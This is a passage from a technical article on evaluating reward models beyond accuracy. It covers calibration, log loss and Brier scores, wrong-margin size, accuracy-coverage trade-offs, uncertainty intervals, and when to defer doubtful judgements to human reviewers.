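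In a second run, on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the judge was poorly calibrated. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. This fits the idea that overconfidence about wrong answers weakens training, but the judge also failed to recognise about a third of the correct answers, and the difference between the policies could again be chance.

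### An experiment that could separate them

Whether confidence helps predict which reward models will train good policies is a separate question from whether changing a reward model's confidence changes the policy. Low confidence might be a symptom of a poor reward model without itself making the policy worse.

To test whether confidence predicts the trained policy's quality better than accuracy does, Zang and colleagues could extend their existing experiment. They have trained policies with 10 of the 26 reward models they audited. Using the other 16 as well, in both the clean and the perturbed setting, would take 32 more runs and remove the problem of hand-picked extremes. For each reward model, they would need to record ordinary accuracy, the drop in accuracy on a few thousand perturbed pairs, mean confidence after fitting the model's scale, the drop in confidence, and the reward variance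 on the starting policy's responses. People would then compare every trained policy with the same starting model, on clean and perturbed prompts, so that a reward model that leaves the policy unchanged gets no credit for stability.

The relevant statistic is how much confidence improves predictions about the trained model once accuracy is known. If the partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, is 0.5, a study would need about 30 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 26 reward models fall slightly short of that, and ten is far too few.

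To isolate the effect of confidence, an experimenter could take one good reward model and transform its scores in several ways that preserve the order of responses to each prompt. Every version would have the same accuracy but different preference confidence and reward variance. Best-of-N and DPO with fixed selection rules would give the same results for every version, so the useful runs would be PPO, GRPO, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, with several random seeds each. The experimenter would also need versions with the same spread of scores but more responses in the wrong order, to compare the harm from wrong preferences with the harm from weak ones.

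If drops in confidence predicted which of the 26 reward models trained poor policies, evaluators would have good reason to measure confidence. Developers would still have no reason to train for confidence if stretching the scores made no difference to the policies.

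## What an evaluation can report besides accuracy

Until someone runs such an experiment, evaluators won't know which measure best predicts the trained policy. Alongside accuracy, they can at least report measures that penalise the faults that matter most for a particular use.

The invented models A, B and C all have 80% accuracy. A's preferences are strong except on the one pair it gets wrong, B's are weak on every pair, and C's are strong even when they are wrong. The model in the last column gives every response the same score.

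| | A | B | C | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.251 | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| Brier score | 0.072 | 0.227 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| Mean wrong margin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | – |
| Accuracy on the three most decisive judgements | 100% | 67% | 67% | – |

A does best or ties for best on every row, but the measures disagree about B and C.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss averaged over the test pairs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between preference confidence and 1. If $q_i$ is the preference confidence on pair $i$,

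$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log q_i, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, and both reward honest probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response and the model gives it a probability of $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 0.7. The expected log loss, $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, is lowest at the same point. A model that exaggerates to 0.95 raises its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27 and its log loss from 0.61 to 0.93. Mean preference confidence, by contrast, would reward the exaggeration.

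No model can remove the 0.21, because it comes from disagreement among people. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the Brier score usually doesn't reach zero even with perfect calibration. Evaluators can therefore use either measure to compare models on the same pairs, but a score of 0.2 on one benchmark may be better than 0.15 on another.

The two measures rank B and C differently because the Brier score, like mean preference confidence, limits the penalty for a single mistake and log loss doesn't. C would stay ahead of B on the Brier score even if its wrong margin were −100, but on log loss it drops behind once that margin falls below about −2.7. Log loss makes sense where one confident mistake does more harm than many correct judgements with small margins, but it can let one pair dominate the result. A single wrong margin of −50 among 100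 pairs adds 0.5 to the average log loss.

Some of the disagreement comes from scale. With the multipliers fitted earlier (6.2 for B and 0.44 for C), log loss is 0.551 for B and 0.569 for C, and the Brier scores are 0.183 and 0.186. B is now slightly ahead on both measures. Evaluators should therefore fit a temperature on separate labelled pairs before using either measure to compare models, and also publish the unfitted figures if anyone will use the probabilities without rescaling them.

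### The size of the mistakes

The mean wrong margin is the average amount by which a model prefers the worse response, taken over only the pairs it ranks wrongly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) used it to test a method that trains reward models on how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. The ratings have seven levels, from much worse to much better. The method learns thresholds that divide the range of possible margins into these levels, so it trains the model to give a pair rated "significantly better" a larger margin than one rated "slightly better".

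They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with this method and with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, then tested both models on RewardBench:

| | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Mean wrong margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest wrong margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

RewardBench's standard test has 2,985 pairs, so these counts imply that accuracy rose from about 85.5% to 90.6%. The paper's benchmark results list 84.3% for the ordinal model, averaged over four categories, but those results and the counts may come from different training runs. Accuracy would have shown the improvement, but not the 87% drop in the mean wrong margin.

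That 87% fall may overstate the change, because it compares raw margins. Ordinal training needs a penalty to stop the thresholds growing without limit, which also keeps the reward scores small. The Bradley-Terry model has no such penalty. If its margins on correctly ranked pairs were also nearly eight times as large as the ordinal model's, its mistakes would be no worse relative to the scale of its scores. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report those margins, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from milder mistakes and how much from smaller scores.

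Dividing the mean wrong margin by the mean correct margin removes differences in scale and gives 0.09 for A, 1.14 for B and 1.33 for C. B's error has a larger margin than its typical correct preference, though on the raw figures it looked as harmless as A's.

An evaluation has to report the number of errors alongside the mean wrong margin, because the mean can rise when the model improves. If a model has wrong margins of 0.1 and 3 and then learns to rank the first pair correctly, its mean wrong margin rises from 1.55 to 3. A small wrong margin also doesn't prove that the two responses were close in quality. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model's errors fall on "genuinely ambiguous cases", but many RewardBench pairs have a checkable answer, and the model may have failed to detect the mistake in the worse response.

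Ratings of preference strength also let evaluators check whether the size of a margin reflects the strength of the preference. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the annotators' rating to within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the margins of three reward models that had been trained with simpler uses of the same ratings. The best of these was within one level 48.7% of the time. Because fitting the thresholds corrected for differences in scale, this comparison is better evidence than the wrong margins that ordinal training makes margin size reflect preference strength more closely.

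### Accuracy among confident judgements

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accuracy changes as an evaluator discards the least decisive judgements. Coverage is the share of judgements that remains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same curve for classifiers that may decline to answer. The threshold for discarding a judgement has to apply to decisiveness, which doesn't depend on the label.

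For A, dropping the least decisive judgement raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. For B and C, keeping only the three most decisive judgements lowers accuracy to 67%, because each model's error is among them. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the curve, since the judgements stay in the same order of decisiveness.

The area under the curve is a single number that mixes overall accuracy with how well decisiveness identifies the errors. A developer who will use one threshold learns more from a single point on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. Estimates become unreliable at very low coverage because few answers are accepted. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate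 based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. Even with 50 judgements, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points if 90% of them are right.

Higher accuracy at lower coverage isn't always worth having. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures the trade-off as

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on the answers given} - \tau)$$

An evaluation can score a right answer as $1-\tau$, a wrong one as $-\tau$ and no answer as 0. WildReward was about 78% accurate on all the normal pairs in RM-Bench and 87% accurate on the half where its preferences were more decisive. With $\tau$ at 0.75, its average score per pair is higher if it answers only on the decisive half (0.06) than if it answers on every pair (0.03). With $\tau$ at 0.6, the penalty for mistakes is smaller and answering on every pair scores higher, at 0.18 compared with 0.135.

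### Intervals around the scores

*RewardUQ* puts an interval around every score to distinguish close calls from cases where the model has seen too little data. Each interval is the score plus or minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty, and the study compares four ways of estimating that uncertainty:

- Twenty small networks, or heads, score the text using the output of one shared language model, and their spread is the uncertainty.
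- Eight sets of add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, do the same while also adjusting the language model's internal layers.
- A model trained with DPO scores the text 20 times, with random units switched off each time.
- A single linear layer produces the score, and a Bayesian formula estimates how well the training data pin down its weights.

*RewardUQ* sorts judgements by whether they are right and whether the two intervals overlap, then combines the results in a ranking score. If $a$ is accuracy, $CT$ is the share of all pairs that are right and confident, and $CF$ is the share that are wrong and confident, the score is

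$$\frac{CT}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

If the test of confidence is a margin of 1 instead of intervals, A scores 0.95, C scores 0.40 and B scores 0. B gets no credit for its four correct answers because none of its margins passes the test, so this measure, like the Brier score, ranks B below C.

The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the 20 heads scored higher when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Models that started from Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained as a reward model, were more accurate and made more confident correct judgements than models that started from the general-purpose Qwen3. The Bayesian layer and the 20 heads gained most from starting with Skywork-Reward-V2, because they don't change the underlying language model. When they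 started from Qwen3, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model.

Making the models larger helped less and less. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models, which the ranking score penalises.

The width of the intervals depends on a multiplier that the evaluator chooses. *RewardUQ* multiplies the uncertainty by 2 for the heads and by 0.5 for the Bayesian layer, and a larger multiplier turns confident judgements into unconfident ones. Twenty heads on one language model, trained on the same pairs, may also share a mistake such as overrating bullet points, and then their interval will be narrow and wrong. *RewardUQ* trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether a better ranking score leads to a better policy.

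### When accuracy is enough

Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-N with a fixed N, and for picking the chosen and rejected responses for DPO if the developer keeps every pair. For these uses the evaluator can report accuracy with its standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, this is 3.5 points for 129 pairs, 1.9 for 448 and 0.7 for 2,985. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. When two models judge the same pairs, the evaluator should calculate the standard error of the difference from the pairs on which they disagree about the order. If one model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the other alone is right on $c$, it is

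$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With the counts from the earlier McNemar example (12 and 6 out of 200 pairs), the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.1. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a standard error of about 4. (Both formulas assume independent pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, the evaluator should average within each prompt first.)

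Best-of-N accuracy is more relevant than accuracy on pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested reward models on 500 role-play questions with five to ten responses each. A Bradley-Terry model trained with a margin term ranked 75.3% of pairs correctly and put a good response first on 53.4% of questions. The paper's own model ranked fewer pairs correctly (74.4%) but put a good response first more often (54.1%). With 500 questions, the standard error of each best-of-N figure is about 2.2 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. A developer who plans to use best-of-16 can measure best-of-16 accuracy directly, on responses from the intended policy. With 500 prompts, each reward model has to score 8,000 responses, and someone has to judge at most 500 that it selects.

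Accuracy stops being enough if the system also uses the scores to decide how many responses to generate. If each response has a probability $p$ of being correct, the number needed for a probability $C$ of getting at least one correct response is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, that is 7 responses when $p$ is 0.5 and 44 when it is 0.1. Park and colleagues estimated $p$ with a process reward model, which scores a solution to a maths problem step by step and can also give a score before the first step. They set a limit of 64 responses. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on the MATH500 problems:

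| | Accuracy | Share of the 64 responses used |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Best of 64 | 47.6% | 100% |
| Adaptive N, original scores | 22.8% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive N, calibrated scores | 46.2% | 64% |

The original scores overestimated the chance of a correct answer so much that the system nearly always stopped after one response. Both adaptive versions used the original scores to pick the final answer, so calibration affected only the number of responses. To calibrate the scores, Park and colleagues had to generate many continuations of partial solutions to 500 training problems and measure how often each partial solution led to a correct answer.

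### Policy-gradient training

For PPO and similar methods, the evaluator should report accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses. The ratio of wrong margins to correct ones is also worth reporting, because a large wrong margin pushes the policy strongly towards a worse response. If users will write with typos or in several languages, the evaluator should also run perturbation tests.

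Scoring eight responses to each of 300 prompts would give 2,400 scores, enough for a rough estimate of reward variance without any labels. Labelling one pair of responses per prompt gives an estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points if the reward model is right 70% of the time. The evaluator has to repeat both measurements during training because the policy's responses change.

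The case for reporting wrong margins is mostly theoretical. Afsharrad and colleagues warn that confidently wrong rewards can severely misguide training, but they didn't train a policy to test this. Some algorithms rescale the rewards, in which case the ratio should use the rescaled values.

### Filtering preference data

Developers can use a reward model to label new preference pairs and keep only the pairs on which it is decisive. For this use, the number of wrong labels among the kept pairs matters. Suppose WildReward labelled 100,000 new pairs and did as well on them as on RM-Bench's normal pairs. Keeping all of them would leave about 22,000 wrong labels, while keeping the half on which it was most decisive would leave about 6,500 wrong labels among 50,000.

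The report should give coverage (the share of pairs kept) and the error rate among the kept pairs, both estimated from the pool of new pairs rather than from a benchmark. If people check 400 of the kept pairs and find that 13% are mislabeled, the estimated error rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Scoring the pool takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into checking labels.

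The ranking score in *RewardUQ* can rank the wrong model higher when a developer plans to keep only the labels a model is confident about. Suppose two models each get 100 pairs right and 10 wrong. The cautious model is confident about 40 of its correct judgements and 2 of its errors, and the more confident model about 70 and 5. The more confident model scores higher, 0.52 to 0.33, but 6.7% of the labels kept from it are wrong, compared with 4.8% for the cautious model. A developer with plenty of unlabelled data would probably prefer the cautious model.

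An error rate also doesn't show what kind of errors remain. If the model's confidence comes from a bias toward long answers, the remaining wrong labels will mostly favour long answers, and a reward model trained on them will learn the same bias. The people who check the sample can detect this by recording the length and formatting of the answers. Filtering also removes many of the difficult pairs, which may be the most useful ones for training a new model.

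### Passing doubtful cases to people

A reward model can also settle the easy comparisons and leave the doubtful ones to a person or a slower model. Zhu and colleagues applied this idea by having the same model reconsider any verdict with decisiveness below 5. The table compares three policies for reconsidering verdicts. The last column is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved by reconsidering only doubtful verdicts.

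| | Share of verdicts reconsidered | Accuracy: none reconsidered | Only doubtful ones | All | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 33% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 83% |
| RM-Bench | 41% | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 76% |
| JudgeBench | 66% | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 61% |

Reconsidering a random 33% of verdicts would achieve about 33% of the improvement. Compared with that, using decisiveness to choose which verdicts to reconsider worked very well on RewardBench and was useful on RM-Bench, but it did no better than random choice on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench result is uncertain because the benchmark has only about 620 pairs, but it is a reason to test any threshold on comparisons as hard as the ones the system will face.

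The evaluator should report coverage (the share of cases that the reward model settles alone), the error rate on those cases, and the accuracy of the whole system including the reviewers. This requires trusted labels for a random sample of real cases, both easy and doubtful. The running cost depends on the reviewer. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained can give an immediate verdict in one token, a competing judge that reasons first used about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench, and a person costs far more than either.

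If the probabilities are calibrated, a developer can set the threshold for review using the costs of reviews and wrong judgements. If a review costs $2, a wrong judgement costs $10 and reviewers are always right, a review saves money on average whenever the reward model's pick has less than an 80% chance of being right. If reviewers sometimes make mistakes, the threshold is lower because reviews prevent fewer errors.
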